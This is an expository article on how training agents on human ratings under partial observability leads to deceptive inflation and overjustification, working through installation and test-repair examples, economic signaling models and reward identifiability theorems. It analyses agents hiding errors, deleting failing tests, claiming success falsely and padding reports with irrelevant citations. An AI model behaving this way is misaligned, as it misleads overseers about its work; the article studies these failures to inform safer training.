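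A rater could respond by deducting less for admitted failures. In the installation example with r at 1, suppose the rater deducts 2.5 for an admitted failure but still 6 for a hidden one. Hiding then scores better only if p_H is below 2.5/6, or about 0.42, instead of 0.83. But a failed installation still leaves the rater 5 worse off. Even if the rater could see everything, deducting only 2.5 would train the agent to attempt any installation with more than a 20% chance of success, although an attempt is worthwhile only above 33%.

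## When does an agent spend effort on looking diligent?

An agent that does good work can still score badly if the rater can't see that work. It can then raise its score by proving what it did, even if the proof takes more effort than the rater would want spent on it. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who spends a whole meeting recounting last week's work. The student is in the same position if the advisor would take a 15-minute account as a sign of a lazy week.

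Emmons gave a household example on the AXRP podcast. A child told to clean the house carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are watching television, will see it. The detour slows the cleaning and disturbs his parents, but it makes them think he has done more.

Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, after the "overjustification effect" in psychology, in which an outside reward weakens a person's own motivation for a task. The resemblance is loose, since their model doesn't include motivation.

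### A success that leaves no trace

In their second worked example, the agent first installs Python. It can then stop or try to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The NumPy installation succeeds with probability p. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a success leaves no log. If the agent adds the `--verbose` flag, a successful installation prints a long log that proves it worked. The rater would rather not see this log, which lowers the value of the result by r.

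After Python is installed, a quiet success adds 5 to the reward, a failure subtracts 1, and stopping adds nothing. If the log mentions Python but not NumPy, the rater assigns probability p_D to the agent having installed NumPy quietly and 1 − p_D to it never having tried.

| What happened after Python | What the log shows about NumPy | True return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet installation succeeded | Nothing | 5 | 5p_D |
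| Verbose installation succeeded | Long proof of success | 5 − r | 5 − r |
| Either installation failed | Error | −1 | −1 |
| Agent stopped | Nothing | 0 | 5p_D |

While a silent log could hide a failure in the CUDA example, here it can hide a success, so p_D measures the rater's trust instead of their suspicion.

With p at 0.5 and r at 1, the three policies compare as follows for a trusting rater and a suspicious one:

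| Policy after installing Python | True return | Observed return, p_D = 0.9 | Observed return, p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the verbose flag | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The rater would want the quiet installation, but training selects one of the other two policies. The verbose installation looks better than stopping when

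p(5 − r) − (1 − p) > 5p_D

which simplifies to

p_D < (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

With these numbers, if the rater's trust is below 0.3, training selects the verbose flag, and the agent loses 0.5 in true return to prove that it did the work. If trust is above 0.3, training selects stopping. The agent then skips NumPy and the rater assumes that it succeeded, which lowers true return by 2.

The same task and log therefore produce both failures, depending only on how the rater interprets silence. With p_D at 0.1, switching from the quiet to the verbose installation is overjustification, because it lowers the average underestimation error from 2.25 to 0 but also lowers the true return. With p_D at 0.9, stopping is deceptive inflation, because it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 4.5 and looks better to the rater than the quiet installation. Stopping also meets the definition of overjustification,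 as did deleting the test immediately in the test-repair example.

No level of trust makes the quiet installation look best. It always looks worse than stopping, by

(1 − p)(5p_D + 1)

because a quiet success produces the same log as stopping, while a failure produces an error. The gap closes only if the installation is certain to work, and even then the two merely tie. A one-line success message that cost the rater nothing would solve the problem. The quiet installation would then look worth 2, its true value, and stopping would look worth 0.

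Lang and colleagues tested the formula with a simulated rater, as in the CUDA example, varying the rater's trust and the effort the verbose log required. The trained policy mostly switched where the formula predicted. In four cases, it still used the verbose flag when the formula predicted it would stop.

### How the cost and the agent's ability change the choice

If a rater dislikes verbose logs more, training can select stopping rather than the quiet installation. Suppose p_D is 0.2. When r is 1, the threshold is 0.3 and training selects the verbose flag. Raising r to 3 lowers the threshold to 0.1, so training selects stopping, which has a true return of 0, even though the verbose installation would still have been worth 0.5. Penalising long reports could have a similar effect on an agent whose rater has no other way to see its work. The penalty discourages the agent from providing proof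 but doesn't help the rater distinguish unproven work from no work.

More capable agents choose the display over a wider range of trust. With r at 1, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, because the agent more often has a success to prove. But in the CUDA example, the threshold for hiding failures doesn't depend on the chance of success.

Suspicion is useful here despite the waste. Lowering the rater's trust from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the true return from 0 to 1.5, which is still 0.5 short of the best policy. Emmons accepts the description of overjustification as a tax on being cautious about an agent. When Filan suggested that he might like a robot that takes pains to keep him informed, Emmons replied that he would not necessarily call overjustification a new danger. He sees it as a tension between wanting good work and wanting to know about the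 work. He also finds some hope in it, because the incentive to hide bad work is also an incentive to reveal good work.

### True displays and false ones

The verbose log is a true display that takes effort to produce. It corrects a rater who would otherwise underrate the work, and an agent that skipped the installation couldn't have produced it. A false display raises the rater's estimate without good work behind it, and may take almost no effort. For example, an agent might run three checks but list ten in its report. If this makes the rater overrate the work and prefer it, the agent is engaging in deceptive inflation, even though the report looks as diligent as one that lists ten real checks.

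Some displays are harder to classify. Emmons imagines a robot that washes the dishes in a room without a camera, then brings out a clean porcelain plate to show its owner. The plate is real evidence, but fetching it wastes time and risks breaking it. One clean plate also proves little about the others, and showing it would mislead the owner if the robot had washed only that one.

A true display can also mislead the rater about its own downsides. In the NumPy example, the rater sees the long log and deducts r for it. Suppose a verbose success also lowers the true reward by h without the rater seeing it, perhaps because the extra output slows down later work. The verbose installation still looks worth 1.5, so the threshold stays at 0.3, but its true return is now 1.5 − h/2. Once h exceeds 3, the agent would do better to stop, but a suspicious rater would still train it to use the flag. The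 rater would also overrate the verbose policy, so the policy would count as both overjustification and deceptive inflation. For a language model agent, the hidden downsides might include extra computing time or files that someone later has to maintain.

### What economists know about costly proof

Economists have studied wasteful signaling since the 1970s. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can observe an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2. Getting y units of education costs the first group y and the second y/2, and doesn't increase anyone's output. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

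Less able workers stay out of education if 2 − y* is below 1, and more able workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. But without education as a signal, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5. With the signal, the less able earn 1 and the more able keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so every worker is worse off even though employers can judge every applicant correctly.

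Spence calls an employer's beliefs self-confirming if the hiring that follows from them produces no evidence against them. The suspicious rater in the NumPy example can hold such beliefs. They take silence to mean that the agent skipped the work, so training produces an agent that always uses the verbose flag. That agent never installs NumPy quietly, so the rater never sees a case that would correct them. A trusting rater, however, will find evidence against their beliefs if they investigate the silent logs of the agent they trained, because it never installed NumPy. Their trust should then fall below 0.3, and further training would select the verbose flag.

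Spence's signals work only if able workers can acquire them more easily than others can. Otherwise everyone invests in them equally, and employers can't tell the groups apart. The verbose log meets this condition because an agent that never installed NumPy can't produce the log at all. A long report doesn't, because a language model can write a page about careful checking almost as easily whether or not it did any. By Spence's argument, a rater should therefore learn little from the page alone. Spence's employers discover that a signal is uninformative when they later see how productive their workers are, but an annotator who never uses the finished work may not discover it.

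The bigger difference, which Emmons pointed out on AXRP, is that the human bears the losses from overjustification. Workers in Spence's model pay for their own education, so they stop when it costs more than it earns them. The agent's reward is simply the human's estimate, so a loss restrains the agent only if the human sees it and lowers that estimate.

Jovanovic's model in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) is closer to the NumPy example because it assumes that sellers can't misrepresent their goods. He concludes that businesses disclose more about quality than is best for society, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. But the equivalent subsidy, a bonus for silent logs, would favour stopping over quiet installation even more, because an agent that stops always leaves a silent log, while one that tries to install NumPy quietly leaves one only if it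 succeeds.

### When seeing the steps makes things worse

Economists have found that showing the rater more of the agent's work can backfire. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing what an expert did and seeing the result. The expert wants to appear able, while the employer wants good decisions and an accurate view of the expert's ability.

In Prat's example, an expert must choose 0 or 1 to match an unknown state of the world, and both states are equally likely. Half of experts are good and half are bad, and the experts don't know which they are. A bad expert's private information is no better than a coin toss. A good expert always recognises state 1, but their information is also no better than a coin toss when the state is 0. An expert whose information points to 1 is therefore more likely to be good, with probability 3/5, compared with 1/3 for one whose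 information points to 0.

If the employer sees only whether the decision was right, experts do best by following their information, and they are right 5/8 of the time. If the employer also sees the decision, following their information is no longer always best for them. Suppose the employer expects them to follow it. If the state is 0, the employer puts the probability that the expert is able at 1/2 after either choice. If the state is 1, that probability is 2/3 after a choice of 1 and 0 after a choice of 0. An expert whose information points to 0 therefore does better by choosing 1. In the best remaining outcome, experts ignore their information and are right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about their ability.

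Prat notes that once an expert has followed their information, the employer would benefit from seeing what they chose. But the employer gets that honest choice only by committing in advance not to look. Prat also shows that experts are less tempted to conform when the employer is more likely to see the consequences, because a bad result then exposes the pretence.

A list of completed steps shows a rater what the agent did, but the rater has to test the finished program to see whether it works. If raters reward the steps they expect from a careful engineer, training may favour those steps even when the agent has evidence that they are pointless. An agent that traces a bug to a spelling mistake could fix it in one line, but might score better after a long investigation. Prat's result suggests that such rewards are riskier when the rater can't check the outcome.

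Prat's experts conform even when the employer sees both the decision and its result, because the employer still has to infer their ability. In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater judges the work itself, so a rater who saw everything would make no errors for the agent to exploit. Prat's warning therefore applies mainly to raters who grade how competent or thorough the agent seems rather than the value of what it did.

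### Length and citations as displays of effort

There is little direct evidence of overjustification in AI agents. To demonstrate it, a study would have to show that training on ratings made an agent better at proving its work but worse at the work itself. In the Qwen Team's web-page experiment, code grew longer, which shows that training can encourage longer code but not whether the extra code corrected an underestimate of the agent's work or created an overestimate. Studies of AI search assistants provide indirect evidence about displays of diligence, because they measure which features of an answer win votes, not whether coding agents run needless tests, write unrequested documents or pad their reports with lists of steps.

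In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from a public website where people put a question to two anonymous search assistants and choose between the answers. They added features of the answers to the standard preference model. Longer answers won more votes (coefficient 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). On their normalised scale, a one-unit advantage in an otherwise even contest raises the chance of winning from 50% to 58% for length and to 55% for citations. Length mattered less than half as much when the user only wanted to look up a fact.

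Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to check, for about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported its claim. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of about 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some irrelevant citations were to loosely related pages, and for others the assistant had invented a connection. Irrelevant citations resemble false displays that take little effort, since they look like research but don't support the answer's claims.

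These results are correlations, and an answer with more citations may be better for other reasons. For example, the model sonar-pro won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved a large amount of web content and 57.6% when it retrieved a medium amount. Models that retrieve more also cite more, so voters may partly be rewarding better research. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also finds that the number of citations no longer has a significant effect when both answers in a conversation cite at least one news source. Length remains the main factor in those conversations.

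Researchers judging answers to scientific questions seem less swayed by length and number of citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collects such judgements, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, less than half of Search Arena's. It also finds a clear preference for relevant citations correctly matched to the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, adjusting for which models wrote the answers and how much their content differed. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. Answers that drew on more diverse sources were 1.8 points more likely to win, and length had no significant effect.

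The researchers who annotated these comparisons had access to the cited sources, and both answers drew on the same retrieved documents. Extra citations were therefore easier to check and didn't indicate a wider search. This fits the idea that displays of diligence matter most when raters can't check them, but the researchers also had different expertise from Search Arena's users and asked different questions.

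Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four language models, which saw the answers but not the sources. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. An instruction meant to counter length bias left at least 97% of each model's choices unchanged. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, had almost no preference for length, but it was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations. Training against Gemma would therefore tend to reward longer answers, and training against Skywork would tend to reward fewer citations.

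## Do the results hold when the agent writes the evidence?

In both installation examples, the installer writes the log and the agent only chooses the installer's settings. A failed installation can leave an error message or nothing, but never a message of success. An agent that writes its own final report can report success even when it has failed. Lang and colleagues briefly raise this problem. They imagine an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the assets are growing when they aren't. They exclude such cases by assuming that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions.

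Their theorem still covers final reports if the report's text counts as part of the environment. This extension and the example below are not in their paper or any other source.

### Counting the report as part of the state

The agent's last action is to write the report. The final state can include the report's text alongside the files, and each state can include a record of earlier steps for the agent to base its report on. The observation function O then returns a blank for every state before the final one, and the report's text for the final state. A given state always produces the same observation, as Theorem 4.5 requires. The belief matrix has one row for each possible report.

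The proof of Theorem 4.5 doesn't depend on what the observations consist of, so its conclusion carries over, with the same conditions. But the agent now has far more control over what the rater sees. The observed return of a trajectory depends only on the report m at its end:

G_obs(s) = v(m), where v(m) = Σ B(s′ | m) · G(s′)

If the agent can write any report after any work, the highest possible J_obs is the value of the best-sounding report. Any policy that always writes this report reaches that maximum, whatever work it did beforehand.

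### An agent that can always claim success

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the rater if the agent finishes it and 0 otherwise. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time. The rater sees only whether the report claims success or admits failure. They value a claim of success at 0.8, because they think it is 80% likely to be true, and an admission of failure at 0, because they always believe it.

| Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
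|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Work and always claim success | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Claim success without working | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Do nothing and admit it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest agent earns 0.8 on the 60% of tasks that it finishes, for an average of 0.48. The two agents that always claim success earn 0.8 every time. Compared with the honest agent, both exhibit deceptive inflation. The one that does no work also meets the definition of overjustification, as did the agent that immediately deleted the test.

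False claims also remove the reward for working. For an agent that reports honestly, working raises the score from 0 to 0.48, and improving its success rate from 60% to 90% would raise it to 0.72. For an agent that always claims success, neither changes the score. The usual pull towards the starting model might preserve a habit of working, but even a small penalty for effort would favour not working. If the developer deducts 0.1 for the computing time of a real attempt, an agent that always claims success scores 0.8 without working and 0.7 with working, while an honest agent that works scores 0.38.

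Making the rater more suspicious doesn't help. If the rater believes claims of success with probability q, an honest agent scores 0.6q and an agent that always claims success scores q, which is higher unless q is zero. If the rater also values false claims at −c, a claim of success looks worth q − (1 − q)c, which is negative when q is less than c/(1 + c). The best-scoring agent is then one that always says it failed, even when it succeeded. The honest agent's score always lies between those of the agents that always claim success and always admit failure, so the rater won't rank honesty first at any fixed level of trust. This assumes that the rater has only the report to go on. Auditing some reports would change the calculation.

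### When raters learn to discount claims

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is its best response to the other's, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

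For example, suppose an agent knows what share of a task it completed, all shares are equally likely, and it wants a rating as close as possible to 0.1 above the true share. It can credibly convey only whether the share is below or above 0.3. The rater responds with the average for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that completed exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, midway between the two, so it has no preference between them. Agents that completed less prefer the lower rating, and agents that completed more prefer the higher one. If the agent wanted a rating 0.25 or more above the true share, its reports could convey nothing.

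An agent trained on ratings is in a worse position, because training favours a higher score whatever the true share was. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who want the same thing in every state of the world, and finds that they gain credibility by "degrading self-serving information". *Robust Communication* (2025) explains that these senders have no incentive to be honest and must be indifferent between all the messages they use in equilibrium. If one message earned more, they would always send it.

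If the agent in the 60% example works and uses both reports in equilibrium, a claim of success and an admission of failure must both score 0.6, so the rater learns nothing from the report about whether the task is finished. Reports can still convey facts that don't affect the score. An agent that has completed one of two equally valuable parts, for example, gains nothing by lying about which one.

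The rater can discount the agent's claims correctly only if they know how often it claims success after failing. Sobel and Crawford's model assumes the receiver has this kind of knowledge, which it calls "rational expectations". An annotator who never learns how the work turned out can't have it.

### When silence counts as bad news

A rater can check some of an agent's claims, such as the number of tests that pass. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, at one extreme and verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but not lie, at the other. An agent's report falls somewhere between the two, depending on how much of it the rater can and does check.

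At the extreme where there is no lying, the result is the full disclosure described earlier, because silence looks like bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. A buyer can conclude that a box with no stated number is empty, and that "at least six" means exactly six.

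Buyers in this example know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can check any stated number for free. Grossman contrasts such facts with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A coding agent's claim that its work is "robust" is vague in the same way. If quality is too expensive to verify, Grossman's sellers can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe. Buyers then treat anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead. An agent offers nothing comparable to a warranty unless its training also accounts for failures that appear after the rating.

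In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can conceal but not misreport them. He points out that the result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A rater who sees only the final report can't verify that the agent has reported everything it knows.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, like a rater with time for only a short report. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that will fit, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. A rater who overlooks this selection can badly misjudge the work. Suppose an agent runs 20 checks on a program, each with a 50% chance of passing, and has room to report five. Five checks chosen at random would all pass about 3%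 of the time, but an agent that chooses which to report can list five passes more than 99% of the time.

To correct for this selection, the rater must know that the agent ran 20 checks and that it reports the best ones. The buyer in Milgrom's model knows how many facts there are. Milgrom suggests studying cases where the number is uncertain and can't be verified, but doesn't pursue them.

Senders are also forced to disclose only if staying silent hurts them. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, many receivers were too trusting. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. An agent doesn't need such expectations to withhold bad news, because a reward model fitted to trusting raters will give higher scores to reports that leave it out.

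### When an assistant has good reason to leave things out

Every summary omits something, and a report that listed all 300 steps of a task would be of little use. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have to limit what that person sees. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person strictly more information.

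Such an assistant doesn't generally hide its failures. In one of their examples, it tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, with a 50% chance of success. The person can then run an experiment that gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person is better off not running it. If the assistant switches logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a successful install and gains 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore does best by revealing its errors. Unlike a rater's score, the reward here depends on what the person does with the information.

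Emmons and colleagues identify three conditions under which interference can be necessary:

- **The assistant knows something that it can't simply say.** A person wants to install one of up to ten available versions of CUDA, but only the assistant knows which ones work with their other software. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list that the person sees. The best policy is to remove the incompatible ones.
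- **The assistant needs to learn the person's preferences.** A person is choosing between two computers, and the assistant will later have to choose for them between one built for graphics processors and one built for ordinary processors. If both current options are of the ordinary kind, the assistant can make one look like the other kind and see which the person picks.
- **The person makes mistakes.** A person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better.

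The short summary's advantage comes from the sigmoid rule that describes a rater's choices. With β at 1, a person who reads the summary sees a choice between settings worth 4 and 0, picks the better one 98% of the time and gains 3.93 on average. A person who reads the manual almost always picks the better setting when it is worth 7, but picks the wrong one 27% of the time when the better setting is worth only 1, so their average gain is 3.86.

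The first reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send the person unlimited messages. The second disappears if the person can state their preferences or responds optimally to the assistant. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. The third reason can remain even if neither side has private information. It is the closest of the three to the case for a short report.

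Their simulation shows that hiding information can also make outcomes worse. A person chose among five products, each with one quality the person could see and another the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. When it had more private information, hiding more products became worthwhile, up to a point. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product.

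Omission can even be informative if the person knows the assistant's policy. If they know that it removes only incompatible versions, for example, they learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, so they use the term "interference" rather than "deception". A well-calibrated prior over possible policies is also enough. If the policy changes between rounds, knowing the initial policy and the rule for changing it is enough.

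These results justify omissions that improve the outcome for the person, while training on ratings favours omissions that improve the score. An omission can do both. Leaving out hundreds of routine commands saves the rater time and needn't change their estimate of the work. Although the short summary in the settings example leaves out how much better one setting is, the estimate of 4 is correct on average. But in the session Transluce examined, the closing message didn't mention that a test had been deleted, and a user who knew about the deletion would probably have thought less of the work.

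## Can the true reward be recovered from feedback on reports?

Ordinary training learns the observed return because the developer treats the rater's picks as if the rater had seen everything. A developer who knew what the rater saw, and what they concluded from it, could try to infer from the picks what the rater values. Lang and colleagues prove that in some tasks the picks determine the true return completely. They also prove that in other tasks, a developer with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs still can't tell whether the rater minds hidden failures.

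### When the rater sees everything

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible value for it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what different kinds of feedback leave undetermined about a reward function. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same feedback, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. This is a problem only if the two functions lead to different behaviour.

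When the rater sees whole trajectories, comparisons identify the true return up to a constant, because how often the rater picks one trajectory over another corresponds to a single difference in return. They may not identify the rewards for individual steps. If every trajectory that starts a job also finishes it, a developer can move some reward from finishing to starting without changing any total. The general version, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the task has ended. Each value of Φ added at one step cancels at the next, leaving only the starting value. If Φ is the same in every starting state, all returns change by the same constant and the best policy stays the same.

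The result depends on the rater making mistakes. A rater who always picked the better trajectory would reveal only a ranking. In the CUDA example, such a rater would prefer success to stopping and stopping to a visible failure, whether the penalty for failure was 5 or 500. The ranking therefore can't show whether a 50% chance of success is worth the risk. Under the sigmoid rule, the rater errs more often when two trajectories are close in value, so the error rate reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other patterns of error would not reveal it.

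### Two outcomes behind one report

Now suppose the rater sees only a report, and the developer knows the belief matrix B exactly. The developer can still learn differences from the picks, but they are between the rater's estimates for each report. The developer must then infer the returns of the underlying trajectories from those estimates.

Take an agent that reports "All tests pass". The rater thinks it 80% likely that the agent repaired the code and 20% likely that it deleted the failing test. The picks show that the rater values this report at 6, compared with another report worth 0. Two raters with very different values would both give that estimate:

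| Rater's values | Repaired | Deleted | Estimate for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to deleting the test | 10 | −10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 |
| Prefers deletion, perhaps because the test is obsolete | 5 | 10 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |

These raters would make the same choices at the same rates in every comparison, so the developer can't distinguish them with any amount of feedback. But one wants the code repaired and the other wants the test deleted. If the developer settles on the second rater's values when the first's are the true ones, the trained agent deletes tests, and each deletion is worth 20 less than a repair.

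Many other values fit the feedback too. If a repair is worth x, a deletion must be worth 30 − 4x. Repairing is better than deleting if x is above 6 and worse if x is below 6. The feedback sets no limit on x, so either outcome could have any value.

### What remains undetermined

Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues covers the general case. A return function G̃ would produce all the same picks as the true return G exactly when

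G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in both ker B and im Γ

and c is a constant. The kernel of the belief matrix, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero for everything the rater might see. In the example, subtracting 5 from a repair and adding 20 to a deletion is such a change, because 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0.

The map Γ takes a reward for each state and adds the rewards up along each trajectory to get that trajectory's return. Its image, im Γ, contains every set of returns that some choice of state rewards could produce. The ambiguity is the overlap between the kernel and im Γ. It consists of changes in the returns that could come from a different reward function but can't be detected from the rater's choices.

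The proof resembles the one for full observation. If G̃ and G produce the same picks, the estimates they imply differ by the same constant c for every observation. Each row of B adds up to 1, so subtracting c from every return also subtracts c from every estimate. G̃ − G − c then averages to zero for every observation, so it lies in the kernel. It also lies in the image, because G̃ and G both come from rewards and a constant can be spread over the steps. Conversely, adding a constant and an element of both the kernel and the image to G leaves the differences between estimates unchanged, so the picks stay the same.

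If each state always produces the same observation and two trajectories look alike, there are fewer possible observation sequences than trajectories. B must then lose some information, so its kernel contains nonzero vectors. The ambiguity disappears only if none of these vectors are in the image, which is possible because trajectories share states. Changing a state's reward changes the return of every trajectory that passes through it, so the rater's choices may reveal the change in a trajectory other than the two that look alike.

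In one of the paper's examples, the length of a gap in the log provides this extra evidence. An agent can enter either of two hidden states, worth x and y per step, that look the same to the rater. If the rater sees one hidden step, they think the agent was in the second state with probability p. If they see two in a row, they think the agent spent both in the same state, with either state equally likely. Ignoring discounting, the rater's feedback reveals (1 − p)x + py in the first case and x + y in the second. These two values determine x and y unless p is one half.

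### Why final reports are a hard case

A rater who reads only the final report gets no such extra evidence. As before, suppose that the state includes a record of everything the agent has done. Every trajectory then ends in a different state, so a developer could produce any set of returns by choosing rewards for the final states alone. The image therefore contains every possible set of returns, and the ambiguity is the whole kernel.

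Suppose the rater considers only trajectories that would have led to the report they are reading. These all have the same observed return, which is the rater's estimate for that report. A rater whose true values matched the observed return would therefore give the same estimates, and make the same picks, as the real rater. So even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, the developer can't use the feedback to rule out the observed return, which is the answer ordinary training would have given.

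The developer can reduce the ambiguity by assuming what the rater cares about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this approach by describing trajectories in terms of features. In the earlier example, the rater thinks a claim of success is 80% likely to be true and always believes an admission of failure. If the rater cares only about whether the task is finished, and finishing it is worth x, a claim looks 0.8x better than an admission. The developer can infer this difference from the rater's picks and divide it by 0.8 to get x.

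But the rater may also dislike false claims. If a false claim is worse than an honest admission by an amount d, a claim of success looks better than an admission by

0.8x − 0.2d

An observed difference of 0.8 fits a rater who values a finished task at 1 and doesn't mind false claims. It also fits one who values a finished task at 2 and would deduct 4 for a false claim. If the rater believed every claim, the deduction d would have no effect on their picks. Feedback on reports alone therefore can't show how much the rater objects to being misled.

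### Why CUDA stays ambiguous and NumPy doesn't

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. The rater values both kinds of success at 10. If they think the two are equally likely, they would make the same choices with values of 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for a success with errors discarded. Each kind of success occurs in only one trajectory, so no other comparison can distinguish these two sets of values.

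A developer who adopted the second set of values would train the agent to discard its errors. If the agent succeeds half the time and hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of 1, discarding errors would appear to return 8 on average and normal logging −1.5. The true average returns are 3 for discarding errors and 3.5 for normal logging.

Lang and colleagues describe only this ambiguity, but their set-up contains another. For simplicity, they assume that the rater is equally suspicious of a silent log whether or not the agent installed the drivers first. If this suspicion is 0.5, the rater values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping after the drivers and −5 for a hidden failure.

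We can subtract 3 from the reward for the starting state, add 3 for every visible success or failure, and add 6 for every hidden failure. Visible results keep their old totals, while stopping and a hidden failure are both worth −2. Every estimate stays the same, so the picks do too. But a hidden failure is now worth more than a visible one, which is still worth −4. The new totals are the observed returns that ordinary training would learn.

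In the NumPy example, the rater can't distinguish a quiet success from an agent that stopped after installing Python. Here the developer can work out the value of stopping from other logs:

1. The agent can try to install NumPy before Python, which always fails visibly. Comparing this with an agent that does nothing shows that a failure costs 1.
2. Another log shows Python installed, followed by a visible NumPy failure. Adding back the 1 gives the value of installing Python and stopping, which is 0 on the scale used earlier.
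3. If the rater thinks a silent log is 90% likely to be a quiet success, they value it at 4.5. Since stopping is worth 0, a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9, or 5.

The true return is therefore identifiable as long as the rater assigns a nonzero probability to a quiet success. The second step assumes that a NumPy failure lowers the return by the same amount with or without Python. This follows from giving each state a single reward, but a real rater's preferences might not be so simple.

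### Training with a model of the rater's view

A developer who knows B and β can build this correction into training. For each candidate reward function, the program sums the rewards along each trajectory to get its return, averages the returns using the rater's beliefs, and predicts how often the rater would pick each log. It then adjusts the reward function until the predictions match the actual picks. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this finds a return function that fits all the feedback, though not necessarily the true one.

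They tested the method on four of the cases described earlier, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they gave to the program. The extra penalty for hiding a failure or printing a long log was 1 in each case.

| Case | Ordinary training | True return | Training that models the rater's view | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | 3 | Hides errors | 3 |
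| CUDA, 10% chance of success, suspicion 0.9 | Attempts openly | −2.5 | Stops | 1 |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.9 | Stops | 0 | Installs quietly | 2 |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.1 | Installs with the long log | 1.5 | Installs quietly | 2 |

Modelling the rater's view produced the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary training produced it in none. The failure in the first case, the CUDA example, fits the theory because that case remains ambiguous. The second case is ambiguous for the same reason, and the authors attribute its good result to "luck". All ten training runs gave the same policy, so something in the fitting procedure, rather than random variation between runs, consistently led to a harmless choice among the reward functions that fit the feedback.

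The corrected agents do better work but get worse ratings. In the second case, the observed return falls from −2.5 to −4.4. A developer who judged the new method by average ratings would see all three improvements as setbacks.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

No developer will know a real rater's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, Theorem 5.4 shows that sufficiently small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return:

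‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(X, Y), where Q(X, Y) = XY(12XY² + 1)

The bars denote overall size, and ρ is an upper limit on the size of the error in B. Y is the largest factor by which B can magnify a return function that comes from rewards. X is large when B makes two quite different return functions look nearly the same. The same limit applies to the error in any policy's average return, so the policy that looks best under G̃ falls short of the truly best one by at most twice that limit.

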